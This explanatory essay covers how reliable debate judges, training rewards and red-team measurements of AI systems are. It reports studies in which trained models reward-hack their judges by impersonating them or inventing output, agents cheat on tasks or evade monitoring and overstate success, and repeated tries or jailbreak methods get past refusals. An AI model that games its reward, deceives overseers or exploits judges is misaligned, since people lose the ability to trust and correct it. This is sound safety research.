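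Voting itself contributed less than the table suggests. Both kinds of vote improved by 19.4 points after the debate, but single judges improved by 16.3 points without any voting. Across the three experiments that supplied the voters, 190 of 324 people (58.6%) were right after the debate. By Condorcet's formula, a majority of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right 62.8% of the time, almost exactly what the study found for simple voting. Weighted voting got 47 groups right (65.3%), and simple voting got 45. The interval around the weighted result runs from 54% to 76%, so this experiment can't show that a weighted vote of three is better than one judge.

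Before the debate, 48.5% of the same 324 people were right, and majority voting lowered accuracy to 43.1%. With 72 groups, the drop could be due to chance, but Condorcet's theorem predicts a drop when voters are wrong more often than right.

Members' initial beliefs mattered more than the voting method. In groups where most members began with the true general belief, the majority was right 83.3% of the time after the debate. In groups where most began with the false one, the majority was right 41.7% of the time, up from 19.4% before the debate. Debate corrected many of these people, but not enough to make their majority reliable. If each juror had a 41.7% chance of being right on every question, enlarging a large jury would make a wrong verdict more likely.

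### Juries of models

For the model juries, Carro and colleagues created the mistaken beliefs by instructing each judge to hold either the true or the false general belief. Each panel had three or seven judges, with one more judge holding one belief than the other. Every debate went to both a panel where most judges held the true belief and one where most held the false belief.

No panel method was significantly more accurate after the debate than before it. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 53.8% under majority voting and from 52.5% to 55.3% under weighted voting. Seven copies did not do significantly better than three. Their weighted vote was right 63.1% of the time before the debate and 62.1% after.

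The design made accuracy near 50% almost inevitable. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged alone, it was right after 93% of debates if told to hold the true belief and after 8% if told to hold the false one. A panel's vote therefore mostly matched the belief the researchers had given the majority. The experiment shows that voting can't remove an error that most of the voters share. It is weaker evidence about panels of models without planted beliefs, which were right about 80% of the time before any debate.

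Carro and colleagues set out to test a proposal by Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), who argue on theoretical grounds that a diverse jury might protect against debaters who exploit a judge's systematic errors. Different judges may have different weaknesses, so an argument that fools one may not fool the others. By the same reasoning, a larger jury doesn't help when its members share a weakness, as the copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did.

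The study found some support for using diverse judges. When seven judges from five models discussed a debate after reading it, their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of seven copies of one model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. But the diverse panels had been right 61.3% of the time before the debate, so half of that gain only recovered accuracy they had lost while reading it. The judges on these panels were also given different demographic identities, so the effect of the models can't be separated from that of the identities. The study did not test simple voting with diverse panels, so the case closest to Condorcet's conditions is still open.

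### What happens when judges talk to each other

Condorcet's theorem assumes that judges decide independently, and discussion removes that independence. In the human groups, discussion raised average confidence from 65.8 to 71.1 out of 100 but did not change accuracy. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time, compared with 5% for judges in the majority.

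When consensus was optional, minority judges in uniform panels who held the right answer gave it up in 26% of cases, while those who held the wrong answer switched to the right one in 18%. Members of uniform panels thus tended to follow the majority whether or not it was right. In diverse panels, minority judges were more likely to switch to the right answer than to give it up.

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from different providers judge whether computer programs were correct, first separately and then in three rounds of discussion in which each saw the others' verdicts and reasons. Running the programs on a full set of tests showed which verdicts were right. Among the 291 programs with usable responses in every round, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round of discussion, while the majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8%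 to 92.4%.

Before the discussion, the majority was wrong about 24 programs, and at least one judge had dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds, it was wrong about 22, all by unanimous vote. A split alone had been a poor sign of error, because judges had split on about 60% of all the programs. Unanimous verdicts were right 93% of the time before the discussion and 92% after it. Close votes were a better sign of error. Across all 600 programs in the initial round, 4–3 verdicts were right 65% of the time and other verdicts 86%. The discussion eliminated close votes by the second round.

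Little of this agreement came from persuasion. When Shu asked the judges to look again without showing them anyone else's opinion, unanimity rose about 80% as much as it did with full discussion. When they saw the other judges' verdicts but not their reasons, it rose 91.5% as much. Even random verdicts attributed to other judges changed opinions, and nine in ten of those changes went towards the random majority. A second verdict from the same judge, or agreement among judges after discussion, is therefore only weak evidence that a verdict is correct.

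These results probably understate how much judges disagree at the start. Shu dropped 309 of the 600 programs because at least one judge gave an unreadable response in some round, and these were mostly the contested programs. Most of the unreadable responses came from one model, and unanimity still jumped when Shu left that model out.

Evidence from outside the panel can correct an error that the judges share, if it arrives early enough. Shu replaced one judge's vote with the result of running the program on a fifth of the tests. Before the judges' discussion, this changed the majority verdict in 8 of 2,037 substitutions, involving two programs, and corrected it each time. After one round of discussion it changed nothing, because a single vote can only overturn a 4–3 split and the tests could not correct the few such splits that remained. Shu recommends running such checks before the judges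 see each other's verdicts or reconsider their own.

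## Does a noisy win matter less when it is only a training reward?

Developers can use a debate's verdict as a *reward* in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. A training run uses many thousands of verdicts, and each one changes the model only slightly. A wrong verdict therefore does much less harm than it would to someone relying on it for an answer, provided the judge's errors are random. If the judge keeps making the same mistake, the model learns to exploit it.

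### Why random errors average out

UK AISI relies on this averaging in its safety case for debate: "Random errors should wash out over the course of training". Suppose a judge marks a model's maths answers and is right 60% of the time, whether the answer is correct or wrong. The model gets a reward of 1 for each approval and 0 for each rejection. Correct answers then earn 0.6 on average and wrong answers 0.4, a gap of 0.2. With a perfect judge the gap would be 1.

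If the judge marks one correct and one wrong answer, the correct one scores higher 36% of the time, the wrong one scores higher 16% of the time, and they tie the other 48%. A single result is therefore weak evidence about either answer. Over 1,000 such pairs, however, the correct answer scores higher about 200 more times than the wrong one, with a standard deviation of about 22, so the total almost never favors the wrong answers.

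Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model mathematically how the gap affects learning. In the model, an AI system writes several answers to each question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If the gap is positive, wrong answers eventually die out. If it is zero, the mix of right and wrong answers doesn't change systematically, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over.

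A small positive gap mainly slows training. By their equations, a judge with 60% accuracy needs about six times as much training as a perfect judge to cut wrong answers from 50% to 10%, and about 13 times as much to cut them to 1%.

Experiments partly support the idea that noise matters less in a training reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty rewards. In one, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which matches a judge with 60% accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a maths test, compared with 75.9% when every reward was correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, even though the average reward was still 0.4 higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

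A good test score also doesn't prove that the rewards taught the model anything. On the same maths test, the related model Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points from random rewards and 29.1 from correct ones. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete more than half of the problems, which suggests that it had already seen the test.

### When the judge keeps making the same mistake

Most of these experiments add errors at random. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), for example, draws new errors each time a question comes up and notes that its controlled tests "do not model persistent verifier blind spots".

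Suppose the judge in the example has a blind spot and approves 90% of wrong answers that end with a claim to have checked the result twice. Only 1% of wrong answers do this at first, so the judge's accuracy is still almost 60%. But these answers earn an average reward of 0.9, compared with 0.6 for correct answers. The table assumes that each kind of answer spreads at a rate proportional to how far its reward exceeds the overall average.

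| Point in training | Correct answers | Wrong answers with the claim | Average reward | Likelihood ratio of an approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 0.5% | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| Peak accuracy | 76% | 9% | 0.60 | 1.0 |
| Later | 20% | 80% | 0.84 | 0.7 |

Accuracy rises at first because correct answers displace ordinary wrong ones. It peaks when approval stops being evidence that an answer is correct, and after that, approval is evidence that the answer is wrong. The reward rises throughout, so a developer who watches only the reward sees steady progress.

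In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) produced such failures deliberately. They trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a checker that was accurate except for one planted fault. When the checker approved any response containing "Certainly", the models learned to begin with that word and otherwise reasoned mostly correctly, but their accuracy stalled. When the word was "python", they learned to write code and invent its output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a checker without faults.

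Faults that made the checker reject correct answers did less harm. When it rejected those in a particular format, the models stopped using that format and eventually caught up. Egashira and colleagues also found that accuracy could collapse even when the checker wrongly approved very few answers at the start. Measuring a judge's accuracy before training therefore doesn't show whether it is safe to train against.

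### Does a critic improve the reward?

An opponent could help by pointing out flaws that the judge would miss. Elasky and colleagues tested this on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, all with checkable answers. A judge weaker than the debaters heard either the proposer and a critic or, in a form of consultancy, the proposer alone, and then decided whether each solution was correct.

The table shows how much debate improved the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and wrong solutions. The last column shows how often the judge had worked through the problem itself when it was right.

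| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points (95% interval) | Judge checked for itself: consultancy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82%, 31% |
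| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67%, 53% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, false endorsements fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while false rejections stayed roughly flat. Reducing false endorsements is more useful for training than reducing false rejections, because endorsing a wrong solution rewards bad reasoning, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

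Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Neither condition held in the last two pairings. When the researchers replaced the 35B judge in the first pairing with a 122B model, the gain shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the stronger judge needed less help.

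They warn that with only five pairings, this is a well-supported hypothesis and not an established law. The logic puzzles were also much harder than the programming problems, so the conditions are hard to separate from general ability. The two null results don't rule out small benefits, because the tests had 80% power only for gains of about 3.3 and 4.6 points.

In a follow-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added three pairings on maths, and debate helped in two of them. One of those two was the gpt-oss pairing, which had gained nothing on code, so the benefit depends on the task as well as the models.

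The follow-up also gives balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on correct and wrong solutions, from which we can calculate the reward gap. For the larger Qwen pairing on code, balanced accuracy rose by 14.3 points, which widens the gap by 0.29. This increase is larger than the entire gap for a judge who is right 60% of the time. For the two pairings without a benefit, the gap changed by about 0.02 and −0.01.

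The judges may have relied too heavily on the critic. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (the share of relevant cases it identified) was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when it was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, which explains some of the drop, but the researchers suspect that the judges often accepted what the critic said without scrutiny. None of these experiments trained a model on the verdicts, so they can't show what happens once a critic learns to exploit this reliance.

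### What happened when researchers trained on the verdicts

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind team trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style maths problems. *Reward hacking* means earning a high reward by exploiting faults in the reward, and RLAIF is reinforcement learning from an AI judge's feedback. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout training.

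The trained model played both Alice, who solved a problem, and Bob, who criticised the solution in at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The judge voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was correct. If six votes favoured Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The baseline had no Bob, and in a third condition Alice's reward was based on the known answers.

| Training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
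|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers. The team estimates a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was really higher, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

The larger difference came after the peak, when accuracy without a critic declined while the reward kept rising, as in the example with the false claim. Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. Averaging eight votes did not prevent this, because the votes shared the same mistake.

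With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak and the judge remained a good guide to correctness for much longer. This matters because developers without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. Slower training may explain part of the delay in reward hacking, since the debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate and only half of each batch trained Alice. It doesn't obviously explain the higher peak.

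Debaters could still exploit the judge. In early tests without a word limit, Bob wrote at great length and won on almost every problem. A blog post by the team, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, reports that accuracy then collapsed. Even with word limits, Bob learned to use bold type and capital letters and to quibble over the wording of problems. Telling Bob to confirm correct solutions made no difference, because Bob earned more reward by attacking those solutions.

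The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its responses to 50 words. Bob then often invented quotations or claimed that Alice had misread the question. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable and brought accuracy close to what the normal judge achieved with one critique.

Judge exploitation also seems to spread easily from one problem to another. When the team cut the training data to a fifth of its size, performance on new problems fell more when training used known answers than when it used the judge's rewards. They suggest that a trick that fools the judge works on many questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

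*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* contrasts these findings with another group's concurrent debate-training experiment on easier maths problems. There the solver's accuracy rose even as the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. This is possible because a reward only has to favour correct answers on average. If a critic persuades the judge to reject 90% of correct solutions and 95% of wrong ones, correct solutions are still accepted more often, by 5 percentage points. But a rejection would be almost no evidence that a solution is wrong, because its likelihood ratio is only 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06.

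The DeepMind team accepts some of this because developers would keep only Alice's first answer and discard the critiques. Even if Bob, the critic, attacks everything, it can still push Alice to do better. But the word limits that restrain Bob may also stop it from explaining a subtle mistake.

The critic may not need training at all. The research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating many solutions and choosing those the judge scored highest. On programming problems, stricter selection raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the loss in accuracy, and also selecting the most damaging critiques, to imitate training the critic, added almost nothing. But the main experiments covered only 28 questions, and selecting among finished answers can't reproduce tricks that a model develops gradually during training.

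### What the safety case needs from verdicts

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out UK AISI's argument in full. The argument requires the judges' *systematic* error to stay below some limit, but it doesn't require every verdict to be right. An AI system is meant to imitate the human judges, so the limit applies to both the humans and the imitation.

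UK AISI suggests testing human judges on questions with known answers, but warns that the results may not carry over to other questions. It also says that nobody knows how low the systematic error has to be. There is also no reliable way yet to show that debaters aren't deliberately avoiding strategies that would get them a higher reward. If they are, they fall short of the best play that the argument assumes.

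Even if all of this works, it guarantees only a low average error rate. That is enough in what Buhl and colleagues call a *low-stakes* setting, where the maximum harm from one decision, multiplied by the number of decisions between retrainings, is small compared with everything at stake. If a bad decision costs at most $1,000 and the developer retrains the model after every 100 decisions, the loss before any correction is at most $100,000, which a large company could tolerate.

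The safety case applies this to an AI researcher working in an isolated data centre. If the AI takes 1,000 actions per project and at most 1% of them are wrong, it can take at most ten bad actions. UK AISI assumes that the system chooses its errors to do as much damage as possible. Even so, ten bad actions are not enough if sabotaging the project would take 50, and resetting the data centre after each project is meant to stop bad actions from accumulating.

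If a single action could cause a disaster, the same 1% error rate would allow ten disasters per project. Even at one random error per 100,000 actions, about one project in a hundred would have a disaster. A scheming system could instead behave well in every ordinary case and save its errors for the action that mattered. Retraining would come too late to undo the damage, so UK AISI says a high-stakes setting would require separate evidence that the system isn't merely behaving well during training.

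## What does a successful attack or a clean run prove?

One confirmed success in a red-team test proves that the system can behave badly. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof". Neither one success nor a clean run can settle how often the system would behave badly.

Suppose an attacker succeeds once in 520 independent attempts. The exact 95% confidence interval for the *harm rate*, the long-run share of attempts that succeed, runs from 0.005% to 1.07%, or from about one success in 20,000 attempts to one in 93.

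The success also has to be real. Suppose a test reports a success 1% of the time against systems that can't produce the behaviour. By Kaur's reasoning, one reported success then raises the odds that the system can produce the behaviour by a factor of up to 100. A clean run barely changes those odds if the behaviour is rare, because the test would probably have missed it anyway.

### The rule of three

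A clean run does put an upper limit on the harm rate. If the harm rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, a clean run rules out any harm rate that would produce one less than 5% of the time, so the limit is the value of *p* that solves

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3 / *n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

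| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest harm rate still open | Chance of such a run if the harm rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 26% | 99% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 59% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | under 0.01% |

Kaur uses the number 520 because AdvBench, a popular set of requests that a model ought to refuse, contains that many. A clean run on all of them is still consistent with a harm rate as high as 0.57%, or one in 174. At that rate, a service that received 100,000 similar requests a day would give 570 harmful replies.

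The last column shows how easily a flawed system can pass. A system with a harm rate of 0.1% would get through all 520 requests without a failure more often than not. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes 2,995 requests, or about ten times as many if the harm rate is 0.01%.

The limit applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark requests resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But the queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks might still be close to what real attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

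### How far a clean run should move a belief

In the odds form of Bayes' rule, a clean run has a likelihood ratio of

[ (1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₀) ]ⁿ,

where *p*₁ is the harm rate of an unacceptable system and *p*₀ that of an acceptable one. Kaur sets *p*₀ at half of *p*₁, because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. For 1% against 0.5%, a clean run of 520 has a ratio of (0.99 / 0.995)⁵²⁰, or 0.073, which divides the odds of the higher rate by 13.7.

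The table shows what happens to the odds of the higher rate after 520 attempts.

| Harm rates compared | No successes | One success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | divided by 13.7 | divided by 6.8 |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | divided by 3.7 | divided by 1.8 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | divided by 1.3 | multiplied by 1.5 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | divided by 1.03 | multiplied by 1.9 |

A clean run is weaker evidence when the harm is rarer, because it is then likely under both hypotheses. In the first two rows, even a successful attack counts in the system's favour. At a harm rate of 1%, 520 attempts should produce about five successes, and at 0.5% between two and three, so a single success fits the lower rate better.

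Kaur calculates the harm rate at which one success and a clean run carry equal evidence. A clean run divides the odds by some factor *F*. One success multiplies them by about 2 / *F*, because the success is twice as probable at the higher rate and the other 519 attempts divide the odds by almost *F*. The two effects are equal in size when *F* is √2, which for 520 attempts happens at a harm rate of 0.133%. Below that rate, a single success is stronger evidence than a clean run, and above it the reverse is true.

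This comparison concerns only the size of the effect. Once the higher rate passes about 0.27%, *F* exceeds 2 and both results favour the safer hypothesis. The comparison therefore does not show that a clean run on one test can cancel a success on another.

The results also depend on using half as the acceptable rate. If the alternative were a system that never fails, a clean run of 520 would divide the odds of a 1% harm rate by 186, but it would still divide the odds of a 0.1% rate by only 1.7.

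The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur imagines a regulator who starts at even odds that a system is unsafe and thinks releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. To divide those odds by 100, the regulator needs a clean run of 915 attempts for a harm rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%. If 100,000 attempts is the practical maximum, a clean run can't halve the odds for harm rates below about 0.0014%. Kaur concludes that developers should stop enlarging benchmarks for such rare harms and look for other kinds of evidence.

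Showing that one system is safer than another takes more attempts than putting a limit on one system's harm rate. To detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power, using a one-sided test at the 5% level, a developer needs

(1.645 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995) / 0.005² ≈ 3,679

requests for each system. Even then, the expected counts are only about 37 successes against 18. A two-sided test needs 4,670. With AdvBench's 520 requests the power is 23%, so a developer who had really halved the harm rate would fail to show it about three times in four.

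Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary (the central result dates from 1983) and that the harm rates are assumptions, because developers publish few measured ones. Some behaviours are common enough to measure directly. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitoring and of overstating success in about 2% each. At that rate, 149 similar sessions have a 95% chance of including at least one case, so even a small test would be informative.

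### When a hundred attempts count as one

These calculations treat every request as a separate trial, which suits a fixed list of requests. But a skilled attacker chooses each request based on the earlier replies, so Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred requests. To get a second trial, the tester has to start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over.

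If a campaign of a hundred requests fails and someone counts each request as a separate trial, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3% on the success rate. If the whole campaign counts as one trial, the chance that the next campaign will succeed could still be as high as 95%.

One campaign can still provide more evidence than thousands of listed requests. Suppose a procedure succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. It fails against 10% of unsafe systems and 90% of safe ones, so one failure divides the odds that a system is unsafe by nine. Kaur expresses this in *bits*, where one bit of evidence doubles or halves the odds. Nine is 2 to the power of 3.17, so the failure provides 3.17 bits. A fixed list would need about 4,400 requests to provide as much evidence when distinguishing a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%.

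| Succeeds against unsafe systems | Succeeds against safe systems | Odds of "unsafe" after one failed campaign | After one successful campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | divided by 9 (3.17 bits) | multiplied by 9 |
| 90% | 85% | divided by 1.5 (0.58 bits) | multiplied by 1.06 |
| 90% | 90% | unchanged (0 bits) | unchanged |
| 50% | 1% | divided by 2 (0.99 bits) | multiplied by 50 |

The first three procedures all have a 90% success rate against unsafe systems, yet they range from very informative to useless. The fourth is much worse at finding problems, but a success with it is the strongest evidence in the table because safe systems almost never produce one.

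Except for the last row, these percentages are Kaur's illustrations. Real ones are hard to obtain. To measure how often a procedure succeeds against unsafe systems, testers need a *positive control*, a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their red-teamers succeed against them. Measuring the success rate against safe systems is even harder, because someone first has to establish that a system is safe.

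A few control campaigns give only rough estimates of how often a procedure succeeds against unsafe and safe targets. If it succeeds against nine of ten unsafe controls and one of ten safe ones, the exact 95% confidence intervals run from 55% to nearly 100% for the unsafe rate and from nearly 0% to 45% for the safe rate. At the least favourable ends of both intervals, a failed campaign divides the odds that the target is unsafe by only about 1.25. The target may also behave better than the controls did because it recognises the test, in which case its clean run is weaker evidence of safety than the formula implies.

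### When can two success rates be compared?

Developers also use attack success rates to rank systems and attack methods. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two such rates are comparable only if the tests behind them cover the same kinds of goals, use the same criterion for success and allow the same number of tries.

The chance of a successful attack can depend heavily on the number of tries. If each try has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

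| Chance per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 32% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 98% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | almost 100% |

The last column comes from a published comparison in which a new attack method scored 89% and an older one 31% against the same model. The researchers generated one response to each harmful request with the older method, but 392 with the new one, and then checked the most promising of those. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that any method with a 1% chance per try would reach 98% over 392 tries, so the two scores can't show which method is better.

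They ran their own version with 100 requests. Changing how randomly the model chose its words left the one-try success rate at around 20%, except at the most random settings. The share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose much more.

An average success rate of 20% per try can come from very different patterns. If 20 of the 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do, the success rate after 49 tries is still 20%. If every request has a 20% chance on each try, nearly all of them succeed at least once within 49 tries. Converting a one-try rate into a many-try rate therefore requires knowing how the chances vary between requests.

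In another test, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated 160 unaltered requests up to 50 times each. The model, one of the safest in an earlier study of 17 attack methods, complied at least once with 83% of them. The best method in that study had scored 88% with around 50 tries, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that some elaborate methods add little beyond what repetition achieves.

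A single report may count success in more than one way. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a test of hacking ability, gives an average success rate of 59% for one set of tasks and reports that the model solved 20 of 22 tasks in another set "at least once". The second figure sounds higher, but extra tries would raise it even if the model's ability stayed the same.

Kaur found a similar difficulty in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Testers drew five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. The card does not give enough information to calculate the rate per response. Each of the four prompts could have produced between one and five harmful responses, so the rate could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%. This is the rate that matters to users, because they receive individual responses.

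Attempts also aren't independent of one another. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, held a public red-teaming competition in November 2026. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, of which 2.8% succeeded. If every message had that chance independently, someone who sent 100 would succeed at least once 94% of the time. Only 26% of the participants ever succeeded, and they averaged 133 successes each. Some of the others may have sent very few messages, but the concentration of successes still suggests that the chance of success varies a great deal with the person and the target. If someone has already failed a hundred times, another hundred tries would therefore probably add less evidence than the assumption of independence implies.

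Different goals can also distort a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests. Models complied with these 31% to 52% of the time without any attack. Some of the requests were innocuous, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests about political activities, they judged that complying with one would clearly violate the developer's policy, complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A high success rate on such requests is poor evidence that a model is unsafe.

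A test's result can depend on how its criterion is defined. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Minh Hoang (2026) told GPT-6 Astra that it was being tested on its ability to play chess and made a chess engine available. The model used the engine in all 20 runs, but this does not clearly amount to a 100% cheating rate, because the instructions did not say whether using an engine counted as the model's own ability. When Hoang added a definition that ruled this out, the model used the engine in none of five runs.

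Five clean runs are too few to show that the model would always comply with the clearer rule, since its true violation rate could still be as high as 45%. But they do show that the definition made a difference. If it had made none, the chance of all five engine-free runs falling under the new wording would be about 1 in 53,000.

### Scorers that make mistakes

The judge in a red-team test, or scorer, has a sensitivity (here the share of real successes that it catches) and a *false alarm rate* (the share of harmless replies that it marks as successes). The success rate it reports is, on average,

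sensitivity × true rate + false alarm rate × (1 − true rate).

Suppose a scorer has a sensitivity of 90% and a false alarm rate of 30%, and 50 of 1,000 attempts succeed. The scorer would flag 45 of those 50 and 285 of the 950 harmless replies. The measured success rate would be 33% when the true rate is 5%, and only 14% of the flags would be correct.

Two equally safe systems can look different if the scorer makes different mistakes on each. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against both systems and the scorer is 80% accurate on both, yet it reports success rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other. Those figures imply that the scorer recognizes 76% of successful attacks on the first system and 90% on the second, and wrongly counts 16% and 30% of failed attacks as successes. If the true success rate were 5% for both, the same scorer would report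 19% and 33%. Researchers found that two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe responses for a harmful one, an error that was rare with other models.

Anyone who knows both error rates can correct the result by subtracting the false alarm rate, then dividing by the sensitivity minus the false alarm rate. For the 33% above, this gives (0.33 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 5%. But a small error in the false alarm rate can change the answer a lot. If the tester had measured the false alarm rate as 27%, the answer would be 9.5%, and if 33%, it would be zero.

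A second scorer can help. In this example, a flag from one scorer has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.3, or 3. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Security* that requiring two independent scorers to agree multiplies their ratios. Two such scorers have a ratio of 9, which raises the share of correct flags from 14% to 32%, but together they catch only 81% of real successes. The second scorer adds nothing if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

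Noumi and colleagues also warn against counting a reply as a failed attack when the scorer could not evaluate it, because such replies are often the most evasive and severe. If 50 of 1,000 attempts are confirmed successes and another 50 are unscorable, the success rate lies between 5% and 10%. Counting the unscorable replies as failures would give 5%, the lowest possible rate.

False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. If the harm rate is 0.1%, 10,000 attempts would include only about ten real successes, but a scorer with a 1% false alarm rate would add about 100 false alarms. Missed successes make a clean run weaker evidence of safety. If a scorer catches only half of real successes, a clean run of 520 attempts can't rule out harm rates up to about 1.1%, twice the limit for a scorer that misses none.

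Some testers measure these errors or try to design tests that avoid them. UK AISI uses an AI monitor to detect cheating in its evaluations. It refined the monitor to reduce false alarms, checked it against cases that people had identified, and presents the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in computer tasks so that software can automatically detect when a model exploits one. This makes detection more reliable for the planted loopholes, but a model may also find others.

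### A cheating rate of 0.8% against 4.1%

In December 2026, Gray Swan published results from a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

The test has 25 scenarios, and each variant of a scenario runs five times, so each model gets at least 125 runs. The actual number must be higher, because the score is an average over the scenarios. With one variant per scenario it would be a multiple of 0.8%, and the reported score is not. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, about as wide as 140 independent runs would give.

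Detecting a difference between cheating rates of 0.8% and 4.1% with 80% power takes about 340 independent runs per model. With 140 runs per model, the power is roughly 43%, and the confidence interval for the difference runs from slightly below zero to about seven percentage points. OpenAI's model may well cheat less often than Anthropic's, but scores this far apart could also come from models that cheat equally often. Comparing the two models on each scenario might be more precise.

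| Comparison with GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%) | Cheating rate | Independent runs per model for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 16,400 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 340 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 123 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | about 15 |

The test is therefore large enough to separate the extremes of the ranking and far too small to order the models at the top.

An average can also hide how unevenly the cheating is spread. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, almost the same as Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher peralice reports a similar pattern in another test, where Fable 5.2 cheated substantially in only two environments and averaged about 10% overall. Opus 5.5 cheated in about 30% of runs in that test, although the two models tied in Gray Swan's.

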